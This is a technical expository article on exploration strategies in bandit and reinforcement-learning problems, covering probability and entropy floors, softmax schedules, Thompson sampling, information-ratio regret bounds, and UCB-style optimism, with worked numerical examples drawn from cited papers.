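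This calls for a probability floor. An entropy floor is not enough, as the 50/50/0 policy showed. *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (2026) gives a rule that turns any policy into the nearest one that meets the floor. The rule subtracts the same amount from every probability, then raises any result below the floor to the floor. The amount is chosen so that the final probabilities add up to one. With a floor of 5 per cent, a 97/2/1 policy becomes 90/5/5.

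Choosing the height of the floor is harder. *Risk-inclusive Contextual Bandits for Early Phase Clinical Trials* (2025) tried floors of 0.005, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 in simulated trials. Its adaptive methods gave reliable confidence intervals only when the floor and the initial sample size were both set in advance to large values. But with a larger initial sample, the methods lost their advantage over assigning patients evenly.

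The floor can fall over time. *Kernel Treatment Effects with Adaptively Collected Data* (2025) proves that its test is valid if every action's probability at time t stays above a constant times t^(−a), with a below one third. A simple calculation also gives one third as the exponent. If an experiment gives a share f of N people the worse treatment, the average loss per person is proportional to f, and the standard error of the estimate is proportional to 1/√(fN). The sum of the two is smallest when f is proportional to N^(−1/3). For a million people, that is 1 per cent times a constant.

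*Benefits and Costs of Adaptive Sampling* (Lin, Ham and Bojinov, 2026) studies this compromise between precise estimates and low regret, and proposes three policies whose combined loss falls at the rate N^(−1/3). The best fixed allocation chosen with knowledge of all the values and noise levels achieves the same rate. Two of the policies mix an ordinary bandit algorithm, such as Thompson sampling, with extra exploration set by a formula. If only precision matters, it is best to sample each arm in proportion to the standard deviation of its reward noise. With two arms whose noise has standard deviations of 1 and 3, this reduces the total squared error from 20/N under even sampling to 16/N. These shares depend only on the noise, so they stay constant as the posteriors narrow.

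An agent could treat the later estimate as part of its reward, and the value of information would then justify continued sampling. But the people who run an experiment often do not know who will use the data or for what, so a floor is a precaution with little downside.

### Randomness as part of the goal

In some theories, varied behaviour is a goal in itself. Under the *maximum occupancy principle*, an agent gets no reward for food or anything else and maximises only the entropy of its future paths of actions and states. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote simulated such an agent on a 5 × 5 grid with food sources in two opposite corners (*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, 2026). The agent uses one unit of energy per step and can't see from a distance whether a food source is full. At zero energy it can only stay where it is, so its future entropy is zero. It therefore looks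 for food to keep more actions available.

This agent's best policy is a softmax over the future entropy each action makes possible. The agent visited both food sources and often switched between them, and how purposefully it acted depended on its energy and its beliefs about the food. Agents built on active inference, a rival theory in which agents seek preferred outcomes and information, mostly stayed near one source. The principle may describe animals well, but it doesn't show how to maximize reward, because it replaces reward as the objective.

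A less radical version keeps the reward and asks for variety as well. A system that generates text or images, for example, should not return the same best output every time. Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh (2026), in *The Tilted Sampling Problem*, study an agent that has to learn one particular random policy, the softmax of the true action values at a fixed temperature. They measure its loss as

sampling regret = temperature × sum over rounds of KL(agent's policy, target policy)

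where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are the same. With an even choice as the baseline, this loss equals the agent's shortfall in reward plus temperature times entropy, the quantity that the original soft actor-critic maximised.

Sampling regret can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the number of rounds, T, whereas the usual bounds on ordinary regret grow like √T. This is because the loss near the target policy is proportional to the square of the error in the estimated values. The agent keeps choosing every action at a roughly constant rate, so after t rounds the squared error has shrunk like 1/t, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T grows like ln T. Ordinary regret depends on the error itself, which shrinks only like 1/√t, so its sum grows like √T.

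The logarithmic bound is also proportional to one divided by the temperature, so it becomes useless as the target approaches a greedy policy. Sampling at zero temperature is the same as choosing the best action, and the algorithm has linear regret in that ordinary bandit problem. *Multi-Armed Sampling Problem and the End of Exploration* (2025), an earlier paper by the same researchers, discusses the apparent conflict between this result and the finding that learning to sample needs no deliberate exploration. Low sampling regret also doesn't mean low regret in the usual sense. If the target policy gives B 10 per cent of the choices and B is worth 0.8, the agent loses 0.02 per round however well it has learned the target.

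### The cost in a stable problem

This constant loss is hard to justify when values are fixed, nobody is observing the agent and only reward matters. At 0.02 per round, the loss reaches 20 after a thousand rounds and 20,000 after a million, nearly all of it after the agent has established that A is better. The obvious solution is to reduce the randomness over time, but the agent has to choose how fast. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues discuss an earlier softmax rule that gives every arm a chance of at least 1/t in round t. That guarantees only about 14 trials of an arm in a million rounds, which is very few for a good arm that started badly. In some problems, this rule's regret grows almost in proportion to the number of rounds.

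They then prove, with two arms, that softmax has a problem with timetables in general. An agent with learning rate η (one divided by the temperature) that already knows both arms' values exactly still takes the worse arm with probability 1/(1 + exp(ηΔ)), where Δ is the gap. For regret to grow no faster than ln T/Δ, the best order that any reliable algorithm can achieve, this probability has to fall about as fast as 1/(Δ²t). That requires η to grow at least as fast as ln(tΔ²)/Δ. An agent that cools more slowly keeps adding regret through trials it no longer needs.

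Cooling quickly is also risky. Suppose the worse arm always gives a reward of 0.5, while the better one gives 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, so the gap in mean reward is 0.2. The proof starts their estimates at 0.5 and 0, respectively. Let η be 4 ln t.

In the first two rounds the agent tries the better arm at most twice, so there is at least a 9 per cent chance (0.3²) that it gets no reward from that arm. Its estimate for the arm is then still 0, which is 0.5 below its estimate for the other. Until it tries the better arm again, its chance of choosing that arm in round t is less than exp(−η/2), or 1/t², which adds up to less than 0.4 over all rounds from the third onwards. The probability that the agent never tries the better arm again is therefore at least 0.09 × 0.6, or about 5 per cent. If that happens, it loses 0.2 in every later round, so its expected regret grows by at least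 0.01 per round for ever. A similar argument works for any schedule that keeps η above 2 ln t by a constant factor from the start.

The two dangers overlap. At exactly 2 ln t, the chance of returning to an arm with a bad start falls like 1/t. These chances add up to infinity, so the agent eventually goes back. But for a gap of 0.2, the first calculation requires about 5 ln t. At 2 ln t, an agent that knew both values would still take the worse arm about 6,600 times in a million rounds and lose about 1,300.

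Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues found a schedule with logarithmic regret. It keeps η at 1, which means nearly even choices, for 16eK ln T/Δ² rounds and then sharply reduces the randomness. With two arms, a gap of 0.2 and a million rounds, the first phase lasts about 30,000 rounds. The agent in effect experiments first and then commits, which requires knowing the gap and the number of rounds in advance. The researchers conclude that standard softmax is no better than epsilon-greedy at limiting regret. Their remedy, Boltzmann–Gumbel exploration, adds noise to each arm's estimate and reduces that noise as the agent tries the arm more often.

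The result depends on having few arms. In *Annealed Softmax Greedy in Many-Armed Bayesian Bandits*, Overman and Bayati (2026) prove that a cooling softmax that ignores uncertainty does nearly as well as possible when many arms are close to the best. In their model, each pull either succeeds or fails, and the prior puts enough weight near a success rate of 1. With a thousand arms whose success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, about ten have a rate above 0.99. If bad luck makes the agent abandon one of them, it has others, and when softmax picks an arm other than the one with the highest estimate, that arm is usually good too. With about √T arms, Bayes regret grows roughly like √T, the best possible rate here apart from logarithmic factors. A purely greedy agent achieves the same rate, so the randomness doesn't improve the guarantee.

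### Fixed entropy targets in control

Soft actor-critic and its successors have used fixed entropy targets in reinforcement learning for years, which makes the field a practical test of the idea. A constant target has some appeal there even when the environment is stable, because the value of an action depends on what the agent will do afterwards, and this changes as it learns.

Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Your Entropy*, compared a per-step entropy target with a budget for the total entropy of a whole run, which lets the agent act more randomly when that helps and less randomly otherwise. They trained agents on eight simulated movement tasks, five times each, for 1.5 million steps. The budget method matched or beat seven other methods on every task. On a task where a simulated humanoid learns to run, it reached an average return of 12,542, compared with 10,829 for the best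 of the other methods, which uses a per-step target.

The budget accounts for less than half of that difference. Zhan and colleagues had also made the humanoid's target 20 times more negative, and that alone raised the rival's return to 11,455. Learning the values of reward and entropy separately raised it to 11,786, and the whole-run budget added the last 756 points. Taken literally, the new target is −20 per action dimension, which allows hardly any randomness. A target 30 times the default did worse, at 11,747. The best fixed level differed between tasks, and the experimenters had to search for it.

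Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, explain how a reward for entropy can lead an agent to the wrong action even after it has finished learning. In their example, an agent chooses between a good state and a bad one. In the good state, a tenth of the possible actions earn 1 and the rest earn −20. In the bad state, every action earns −1. An agent that can pick its actions precisely should choose the good state. But at a temperature of 1, the agent is also rewarded for acting randomly, which loses nothing in the bad state but usually earns −20 in the good one. With the entropy reward included, the good state is worth about −0.6 and the bad one about −0.3, so the agent prefers the bad one.

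Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in more realistic simulations, with five runs per task. They compared soft actor-critic with PPO, a common method that does not count entropy in its values. Soft actor-critic did worse at steering a fast vehicle, flying a quadrotor and controlling a four-legged robot. It did better on three other tasks, including one where the agent had to find its way around a wall and PPO got stuck. When they let the soft actor-critic agent ignore entropy in the states where it distorted the values most, the agent did better on the vehicle and quadrotor tasks. They do not propose this as a practical method because it requires comparing the two sets of values across the whole range of actions.

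A fixed temperature can also make wandering worthwhile. Mohammadpour and colleagues placed an agent on an n-dimensional grid, where it lost 1 point for every step before it reached the far corner. It had 2n possible moves, so at a temperature of 0.4, moving completely at random earned an entropy bonus of 0.4 × ln(2n) per step, which is 0.99 in six dimensions and 1.06 in seven. Above six dimensions, the agent took extremely long to reach the goal, as expected when the bonus exceeds the penalty. Dividing the temperature by the logarithm of the number of actions removes the effect.

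### Entropy floors in training language models

Developers now train language models on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, by rewarding correct solutions. Each token, or word fragment, that the model generates is an action. Policy entropy usually falls fast during this training, and the model may settle on a few lines of reasoning before it has tried others.

*PAEC* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets an entropy floor at a fixed fraction of the average entropy during the first training updates. A penalty applies only below the floor and grows with the square of the shortfall. The average gives more weight to positions where the model's options are evenly balanced, on the grounds that randomness is more useful at a decisive step of a proof than in its formatting. A small entropy bonus always applies at the same positions.

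They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for 720 updates and tested it on five sets of mathematics problems, taking the majority answer over 8 to 32 attempts. The new method averaged 41.6 per cent, compared with 35.5 for the same training without entropy control (GRPO), 37.0 for a uniform entropy bonus, and 38.7 for a bonus whose strength adapts to difficulty and training progress. The new method scored 38.8 without the floor, and 38.3 with the floor but no weighting by position. Scores on single attempts improved less, from 30.3 under GRPO to 32.7, and the adaptive bonus was barely behind at 32.4.

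Most of the new method's gain over GRPO comes from three competition tests of 30 problems each, where it solved nine more problems in total. On the largest set, with 500 problems, it gained 3 points. These results modestly support an entropy floor and more strongly support choosing where the randomness goes. But the weights do not measure uncertainty about action values, because a model can also give two words similar probabilities when both would do equally well.

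## Thompson sampling: choose each action as often as it may be the best

Thompson sampling draws one plausible value for each action from the agent's posterior and picks the action with the highest draw. Its randomness comes from the posterior, so nobody has to set a temperature, a target entropy or a share of random picks. William Thompson proposed it in 1933 for medical trials with two treatments. According to Russo and colleagues, academics largely ignored it for about eighty years, although several people rediscovered it independently. Interest revived after two studies in 2010 and 2011 found that it performed very well in practice, and Microsoft, Google and LinkedIn are among the companies that have used it since.

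### One draw for each action

In each round, the agent

1. draws one value for each action from its posterior for that action's value,
2. chooses the action with the highest draw,
3. observes the reward, and
4. updates its posterior for the chosen action.

In the running example, the draw for arm A is always 1.0, because the agent knows A's value. If the draw for arm B in the wide case is 1.13, the agent tries B. If B then gives a reward of 0.4, the estimate of B's value drops from 0.8 to 0.72 and the standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.447, and the agent takes its next draw for B from this new posterior.

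Russo and colleagues warn against the common mistake of drawing a plausible next reward instead of a plausible average reward. An agent that drew single rewards for both arms would choose B 45 per cent of the time when s is 0.5 and 44 per cent when s is 0.1, because reward noise would dominate the draws.

### Entropy equal to the doubt about which action is best

The draws follow the same distribution as the agent's beliefs about the true values. So the chance that an action has the highest draw is also the probability, given the data, that the action is the best one:

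chance of choosing an action = posterior probability that it is the best action

Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, note that some people call the method probability matching, because it chooses each action with the probability that the action is best, given the agent's current beliefs. The agent doesn't have to calculate these probabilities. If it draws one set of action values from its beliefs and takes the action with the highest value, it chooses each action with the right probability.

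In every round, the policy's entropy equals the entropy of the agent's beliefs about which action is best, because the agent chooses each action with the probability that it is best. When s is 0.5, B has a 34 per cent chance of being better than A, so the agent chooses B 34 per cent of the time and its policy entropy is 0.64 nats. When s is 0.1, the agent chooses B 2.3 per cent of the time and the entropy is 0.11 nats. To get the same behaviour from softmax, someone would have to lower the temperature from 0.31 to 0.053 at the right moment.

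The method also directs exploration to actions that may be the best. For the three actions with 600 successes in a thousand trials, 400 in a thousand, and two in five, Russo and colleagues report that Thompson sampling chooses them about 82, 0 and 18 per cent of the time, respectively. Nearly all its exploration therefore goes to the action it has tried only five times.

This entropy depends on the estimated values as well as the posterior variance. Suppose the agent tries B in the wide case and gets a reward of 1.8. Its variance for B falls from 0.25 to 0.20, but its estimate rises to 1.0, the same as A's. It now chooses each arm half the time, so the policy entropy rises from 0.64 to 0.69. A single result can raise the entropy in this way, but averaged over the possible results, new information never raises it.

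Matching also brings an agent back to B after bad luck. After a first reward of −0.25 from B, the agent that followed the Gittins index never chose B again. A Thompson sampling agent with the same beliefs chooses B with a probability of 18 per cent in each round, which is B's remaining chance of being the better arm, so it tries B again after five or six rounds on average. It stops exploring only as the evidence shows which arm is better.

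When choices have later consequences, it matters how long the agent acts on each hypothesis it draws. Russo and colleagues describe a chain of positions in which the agent starts in the middle and the reward is N steps away, at either the left or the right end. An agent that draws a new hypothesis at every step wanders at random and needs at least 2ᴺ attempts on average (about a million for N = 20) to find the reward. An agent that draws once and acts on that hypothesis for the whole attempt walks straight to one end, and then knows where the reward is.

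### Paying for information with regret

Probability matching sounds reasonable, but that doesn't show that it earns much reward. Russo and Van Roy's argument for it compares what the agent loses in a round with what it learns. They define

information ratio = (expected regret in the round)² / (expected fall in the entropy of the best action)

*Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Tse and Van Roy, 2017) describes the ratio as roughly the regret incurred per bit of information about which action is best. In the wide case, one trial of B lowers the entropy from 0.64 to 0.58 nats on average. The agent tries B in 34 per cent of rounds, so its expected information gain is about 0.022 nats per round. Its expected regret is 0.184 per round, and the ratio is about 1.5. A greedy agent would have a lower expected regret, 0.115, but it would learn nothing, so its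 ratio would be infinite.

The bound on total regret then takes three steps. By the definition of the ratio, the expected regret in each round is the square root of the ratio times the information gained. Next, suppose the ratio never exceeds some number Γ. For a given total of information, the sum of the square roots is largest when every round brings the same amount, so the regret over T rounds is at most √(Γ × T × total information). And the agent can't expect to remove more entropy than it started with, because entropy never falls below zero. Together these give

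Bayes regret ≤ √(Γ × initial entropy of the best action × T)

Any policy with a bounded ratio satisfies this inequality. What remains is to show that Thompson sampling has one, and here the matching does the work. Because the agent picks each action as often as that action is best, its expected regret is an average of this difference over the actions:

(expected reward of the action if it is the best) − (expected reward of the action)

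If the differences are large, learning that an action is the best would change the rewards the agent expects from it, so the action's rewards are also informative about whether it is the best. The agent therefore can't have a large expected regret in a round without learning a lot. Russo and Van Roy prove that the ratio is at most K/2 for K actions when rewards lie within a range of 1.

With two such actions and an even prior, the bound over 10,000 rounds is √(1 × 0.693 × 10,000), or about 83. If the prior gives one action a 97.7 per cent chance of being best, the bound drops to about 33. The bound is lower when the agent starts with less doubt about which action is best, however uncertain it is about other things.

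The bound also improves when trying one action gives information about others. Suppose a website has a thousand advertisements, each with five known features, and the average reward is a weighted sum of the features with unknown weights. Showing any advertisement then helps the agent learn the weights, and the ratio is at most 5/2 instead of 1,000/2. If each advertisement is equally likely to be the best under the prior, the bound for 10,000 rounds is about 420, compared with 5,900 for unrelated advertisements.

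*A Bit Better?* (Devraj, Van Roy and Xu, 2021) studies a problem in which one of K arms is slightly better than the rest. It proves that at some point the ratio is at least K/20 whatever the agent does, so the K/2 limit cannot be lowered by more than a constant factor. In the paper's simulations, however, the ratio fell quickly as the agent learned. Accounting for this fall gives a bound of 6√(2KT) for Thompson sampling, which no longer depends on the entropy (which can be as large as ln K) and is the best possible up to a constant factor.

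One of their simulations had 100 arms, with a success rate of 50.5 per cent for the best and 50 per cent for the others, and ran for two million rounds. Russo and Van Roy's formula gives an upper bound on regret of about 21,500 here, while an agent that picked arms at random would have an expected regret of only 9,900. The bounds are good evidence about how regret grows with the number of rounds and actions, but they predict its size in a given problem poorly.

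### Guarantees for a single fixed problem

For an agent with a poor prior, regret on the one problem it faces may matter more than Bayes regret. *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (Agrawal and Goyal, 2012) proved that regret with N arms over T rounds grows no faster than √(NT ln T). According to Russo and Van Roy, this holds for any fixed values of the arms when rewards are binary and the agent starts from a uniform prior.

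Over a long run on one problem, regret grows much more slowly. Lai and Robbins showed in 1985 that an algorithm which does well on every problem must try each worse arm about (ln T)/D times in T rounds, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between that arm's rewards and the best arm's. Russo and Van Roy credit several papers, by Agrawal and Goyal and by Kaufmann, Korda and Munos, with proving that Thompson sampling attains this limit from a suitable uninformative prior. For two arms with success rates of 0.5 and 0.7, D is 0.087, so the limit is about 160 trials of the worse arm in a million rounds, for a regret of about 32.

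A rough calculation suggests why Thompson sampling achieves this. After n trials of the worse arm, the chance that its draw exceeds the best arm's value falls roughly like exp(−nD). Once n reaches (ln t)/D, that chance is about 1/t, so further trials become rare. Unlike softmax, Thompson sampling needs no schedule tuned to the unknown gap, because the width of the posterior reflects how many trials the agent has made.

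These guarantees assume that the agent draws from its exact posterior, which is often impractical in complicated models.

### Doubt is not the same as something to learn

Even with an exact posterior, the agent's doubt about the best arm may be a poor guide to how often it should experiment. Qu, Namkoong and Zeevi (2025), in *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling*, make this criticism by asking what the method optimises. With x for the expected reward of the next choice, they show that with two arms Thompson sampling picks the policy that minimises

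(E[largest action value] − x)² + penalty × x

The squared term favours a greedy choice, and the penalty favours trying the other arm. The penalty is the covariance between the difference in the arms' values and the sign of that difference. It is large when the agent is unsure which arm is better and choosing the wrong one would lose a lot of reward. In the wide case the penalty is 0.37 and the best x is 0.931, which equals the average reward from choosing A 66 per cent of the time and B 34 per cent.

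Making the penalty larger or smaller can stop the agent from exploring. At 0.6 times the usual penalty, the agent in the wide case would choose A in every round and never learn about B. Qu and colleagues prove that for every multiplier other than 1, there is some prior under which the agent commits to one arm even though the other may be better.

They object to the penalty itself because it measures uncertainty but ignores what could be learned from a trial. Suppose one arm has an estimated value of 1 with a standard deviation of 10, and another has an estimate of −1 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The first arm looks better and trying it would also provide far more information, so there is no reason to choose the second. But Thompson sampling chooses the second arm 42 per cent of the time, because that is its probability of being the best. Each time, it gives up 2 in expected reward for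 almost no information.

For comparison, Qu and colleagues derive the policy that minimises the sum of squared expected regret over all future rounds. They chose this objective because ordinary regret over T rounds is at most √(that sum × T). With one known and one unknown arm, and the unknown arm's estimate lower, the solution is

chance of trying the unknown arm = value of perfect information per round / expected reward given up by a trial

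or 1 if the ratio is greater than 1. For arm B, this gives 0.115/0.2 in the wide case and 0.00085/0.2 in the narrow one. The table adds a still wider posterior.

| s | Thompson sampling's chance of B | Policy entropy | Squared-regret policy's chance of B | Policy entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 42% | 0.68 | 100% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 34% | 0.64 | 58% | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 0.11 | 0.4% | 0.03 |

By this standard, the number of times an agent tries B should rise more steeply with uncertainty than it does under Thompson sampling, which tries B too rarely when there is much to learn and too often when there is little. The entropy of the choice, however, should rise and then fall back to zero, because an agent that is sufficiently unsure about B should try it with probability 1.

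Qu and colleagues simulated an unknown arm whose estimated value equalled the value of the known arm. Averaged over 20,000 runs, their policy had substantially lower regret than Thompson sampling. This test favours their policy, because trying the unknown arm has no expected loss at first, so the policy starts by trying it with certainty. The policy randomises because its objective squares the expected loss in each round. For the same total, two moderate losses add less to a sum of squares than a small loss and a large one, so the policy does better by randomising. An agent that minimises expected regret without squaring it has no such reason to randomise.

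### Still experimenting in the last round

Thompson sampling takes no account of how many rounds are left. O'Donoghue and Lattimore point out that elapsed time affects its policy only through the posterior. In the final round the agent can no longer use what it learns, but in the wide case it still chooses B 34 per cent of the time, which lowers its expected reward by 0.069. The value-of-information calculation also rules out a single trial of B in earlier rounds if fewer than about nine rounds would follow it.

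This loss is small when there are few arms. With one known arm and one unknown arm, the agent gives up at most about 0.17 posterior standard deviations per round relative to a greedy choice, whatever the estimates are. If it has tried the unknown arm often by the end, the posterior standard deviation is small, so it loses little. An agent that does not know when the problem will end may even prefer a rule that does not depend on the number of rounds left.

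The loss is serious when there are more arms than rounds. Russo and colleagues imagine a gambler who plays a machine with many arms while waiting for friends. Suppose the machine has a thousand arms, each with a success rate equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and there is time for only ten plays, too few to search for the best arm. In nearly every round, some untried arm will have a draw close to 1, so Thompson sampling moves to a new arm even after a success. It wins about 5 times in 10. A gambler who moves to a new arm only after a failure wins about 6.5 times.

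One remedy is satisficing Thompson sampling, which Russo, Tse and Van Roy proposed in their paper on time-sensitive problems. It looks for an action that is close enough to the best, which takes less exploration. *Thompson Sampling with Information Relaxation Penalties* (Min, Maglaras and Moallemi, 2019) instead takes the number of rounds into account. Its agent plans as if it could see future rewards but incurs a penalty for using that knowledge. Different penalties produce different policies, which range from Thompson sampling, the simplest, to the true optimum, which is too hard to compute. In the paper's simulations, the new policies did particularly well when the limit on rounds mattered. They need more computation than Thompson sampling, and the agent has to know the limit.

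### Opponents and constraints

Thompson sampling can fail outright when the agent's reward also depends on an opponent. O'Donoghue and Lattimore give a small game, taken from earlier work, in which the agent receives these payoffs:

| | Opponent plays top | Opponent plays bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays left | r | 0 |
| Agent plays right | 0 | −1 |

The agent knows everything except r, which is equally likely to be 1 or −1. If r is 1, left is always the better choice and guarantees at least 0. If r is −1, the safest policy is to choose left or right by tossing a coin, which loses half a point per round on average.

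In this setting, a Thompson sampling agent draws a value of r and plays the policy that would be safest if that value were correct. So it plays left in half of all rounds and tosses the coin in the other half. Suppose r is really 1 and the opponent always plays bottom. Left then gives a reward of 0 and right gives −1. Each round with a coin toss has an expected regret of one half, which averages to one quarter over all rounds. The agent can observe r only when it plays left and the opponent plays top. Since the opponent never plays top, the agent's beliefs stay at 50/50 and its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, reaching about 250 after a thousand.

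The proof for ordinary bandits relies on the fact that an agent that takes an action because it might be the best gets evidence about whether it is. This fails in the game, where the agent tosses a coin because r might be −1, but the result provides no evidence about r. The agent has positive regret and gains no information, so its information ratio is infinite. An agent that always played left would have avoided this problem. If r were −1 and the opponent switched to top to exploit this, the agent would see the loss and immediately know r. O'Donoghue and Lattimore's method, variational Bayesian optimistic sampling, plays left every time.

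In larger games, with 50 choices for each side and random payoffs, Thompson sampling did moderately well when both players used it. But it did very badly against an opponent who knew the payoffs and the agent's policy and always chose the most damaging reply.

Constraints cause a similar problem. Suppose a hospital wants the treatment policy with the best average recovery that keeps average side effects below a limit, but knows neither average in advance. The best policy may be a fixed mixture of treatments, and mathematically the problem is a game against an opponent who sees the policy and penalizes the agent for breaking the limit. If the agent samples a value for the side effects that is too low, it will adopt a policy that breaks the limit, and an overcautious policy in the next round does not make up for the violation.

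O'Donoghue and Lattimore simulated a problem of this kind with 50 actions and 25 constraints, using eight random seeds. Under Thompson sampling, the violations shrank at first, then levelled off above zero, and regret appeared to grow linearly. Under their own method, the violations converged towards zero. The evidence of linear regret in problems with constraints comes only from simulation, unlike the evidence for the small game.

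## Optimism: give uncertain actions a bonus and do not randomise

An optimistic agent scores each action by the highest value that is still plausible given the data, then takes the action with the highest score. This score, the estimated value plus the exploration bonus, is called an *upper confidence bound*, or UCB. Uncertain actions therefore get more trials, as they do under Thompson sampling, but the agent does not randomise. If it breaks ties by a fixed rule, its policy puts all the probability on one action in every round (Russo and Van Roy, 2013, *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling*), so its policy entropy is always zero.

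Suppose the agent scores each arm by the 97.5 per cent quantile of its posterior, which is 1.96 standard deviations above the mean. Arm A scores 1.0 because the agent knows its value. In the wide case, arm B scores 0.8 + 1.96 × 0.5, or 1.78, so the agent tries it. In the narrow case, B scores 0.996, so the agent stays with A. A Thompson sampling agent would choose B 34 per cent of the time in the wide case and 2.3 per cent of the time in the narrow case.

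As the agent tries B, the bonus shrinks. If B is really worth 1.3, its estimate rises and the agent normally stays with it. If the estimate remains at 0.8, B's score drops below 1.0 after 93 trials and the agent goes back to A. A first reward of −0.25 made the Gittins agent with a discount factor of 0.9 give up on B, but here it leaves B's score at 1.47, so the agent tries B again.

### Why wrong choices run out

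The best-known optimistic rule is UCB1, from Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*. It needs no prior, only rewards between 0 and 1. The agent tries every action once. In each later round t it picks the action with the highest

average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

where n is the number of times it has tried that action. In round 1,000, the bonus is 0.53 for an action with 50 trials and 0.17 for one with 500.

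The bonus comes from a standard inequality. The average of n such rewards misses the true value by c or more in a given direction with probability at most exp(−2nc²). When c is the UCB1 bonus, this bound is 1/t⁴.

Now suppose the agent picks an action that is worse than the best one by a gap Δ. At least one of these must be true:

- the best action's average is too low by at least its bonus,
- the chosen action's average is too high by at least its bonus, or
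- Δ is smaller than twice the chosen action's bonus.

If each action's average is off by less than its bonus, the best action scores more than its true value, and the chosen action scores less than its true value plus twice its bonus. The algorithm can then choose a worse action only if twice that action's bonus is larger than the gap between its true value and the best action's.

Errors in the averages are rare. Auer and colleagues add up their probabilities over all rounds and all possible numbers of trials, and find that they account for at most π²/3, or about 3.3, wrong choices of each action. The remaining wrong choices need a wide interval, and every such choice narrows it. Once the agent has tried the action 8 ln T/Δ² times, two bonuses no longer cover the gap. Each wrong choice loses Δ, so after T rounds

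regret ≤ (sum over worse actions of 8 ln T/Δ) + 4.3 × (sum of the gaps)

A small gap makes the bound larger, because the agent needs many more trials to detect it, although each of them loses less.

Little of this depends on the exact bonus. *Why Most Optimism Bandit Algorithms Have the Same Regret Analysis* (2025) applies one argument of this kind to various optimistic rules, including some that use a posterior standard deviation. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) uses a slightly smaller bonus, √(3 ln t / 2n), which reduces the constant from 8 to 6.

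### The fewest trials a reliable agent can make

Some of this experimenting is unavoidable. The Lai–Robbins limit requires at least about (ln T)/D trials of each worse action, where D is the divergence between that action's rewards and the best action's. *On Bayesian Index Policies for Sequential Resource Allocation* (Kaufmann, 2018) states the limit for any algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than every power of T on every problem in the family.

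A rough argument explains the logarithm. Suppose a second problem is identical except that the worse action is now slightly better than all the others. If the agent tries that action n times, the second problem produces results typical of the first with probability about exp(−nD). When that happens, the agent neglects what is now the best action for nearly all T rounds, so its expected regret in the second problem is roughly proportional to T × exp(−nD). This grows like a power of T unless n is at least about (ln T)/D.

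For the earlier pair of arms with success rates of 0.5 and 0.7, the limit was about 160 trials in a million rounds, while the UCB1 guarantee allows nearly 2,800. Auer and colleagues note that D is never less than 2Δ², so their guarantee is always at least 16 times the limit. Most of the excess in this example comes from the proof, because a UCB1 agent largely stops returning to an arm after roughly 690 trials, when the bonus is about as large as the gap. A more complicated rule in the same paper, UCB2, commits to increasingly long runs of one action and can bring the guarantee close to (ln T)/(2Δ²), or about 170 trials.

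When rewards are normal with noise variance v, D is Δ²/(2v), and the lowest possible regret is about 2v ln T/Δ for each worse arm. If arm B is worth 0.8, that means 690 trials of B and a regret of 138 in a million rounds. Barbier-Chebbah, Masson and colleagues (2023), in *Approximate information maximization for bandit games*, reach this limit with a deterministic rule that has no explicit bonus. Their agent uses an approximate formula to choose the action that it expects to give the most information about the value of the best arm. Usually that action is the arm that already looks best.

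### A bonus that keeps growing

*Bayes-UCB* applies optimism to a posterior. In round t, an action's score is the posterior quantile at

1 − 1/(t × (ln t)^c)

for a constant c. Kaufmann proves that a slight variant, with c at 7 or more, reaches the Lai–Robbins limit for a broad family of reward distributions and many priors. In practice c is often set to zero, which gives the quantile 1 − 1/t.

With that simpler quantile, the level in round 40 is 97.5 per cent, and the agent in the narrow case is still ignoring B. In round 44 the quantile passes two standard deviations above the mean, B's score passes 1.0, and the agent tries B. The trial narrows the posterior and B's score drops, so the agent ignores B again until the rising quantile lifts the score enough for another trial.

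Russo and Van Roy explain that the bonus has to grow because there is always some chance that an unlikely run of rewards has made a good action look bad. If the quantile stayed at 97.5 per cent, an agent that had gone back to arm A would never return to B, just like an agent that follows the Gittins index. *Optimistic Gittins Indices* (Gutin and Farias, 2016) proves that for any fixed discount factor, the Gittins agent's regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

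Gutin and Farias solve this by raising the discount factor over time, to 1 − 1/t in round t. Russo's formula for patient agents implies that the Gittins index is then close to the Bayes-UCB score. A discount factor of 1 − 1/t also gives an effective horizon of t rounds, so the agent plans as if the problem will last about as long again as it already has. Gutin and Farias simplify the index by supposing that one play will reveal an arm's true value, and they prove that this rule reaches the Lai–Robbins limit when rewards are successes or failures.

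This is a reasonable guess for an agent that doesn't know when the problem will end, but an agent that does know can lose a lot of reward by using it. The table shows how a Bayes-UCB agent behaves in the narrow case if it uses the quantile 1 − 1/t and its estimate of B stays at 0.8. The last column is the most that perfect information about B could add on average.

| Rounds in total | Bonus at the end, in posterior standard deviations | Trials of B | Reward given up | Value of perfect information |
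|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.58 | 66 | 13 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 3.09 | 139 | 28 | 0.85 |
| 10,000 | 3.72 | 246 | 49 | 8.5 |
| 100,000 | 4.26 | 355 | 71 | 85 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.75 | 465 | 93 | 850 |

In a problem of 200 rounds, the agent gives up 13 in reward for information worth at most 0.17. Over a million rounds, the information could be worth much more than the reward given up to get it. The bonus does not account for this difference, because it depends on how many rounds have passed rather than how many are left.

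Some optimistic rules are closer to the reward-maximising solution. Kaufmann uses approximations to that solution to motivate replacing the logarithm of the round number in the bonus with a term that also falls as the agent tries the action more often. She proves that two rules of this kind still reach the Lai–Robbins limit.

### One regret calculation for both methods

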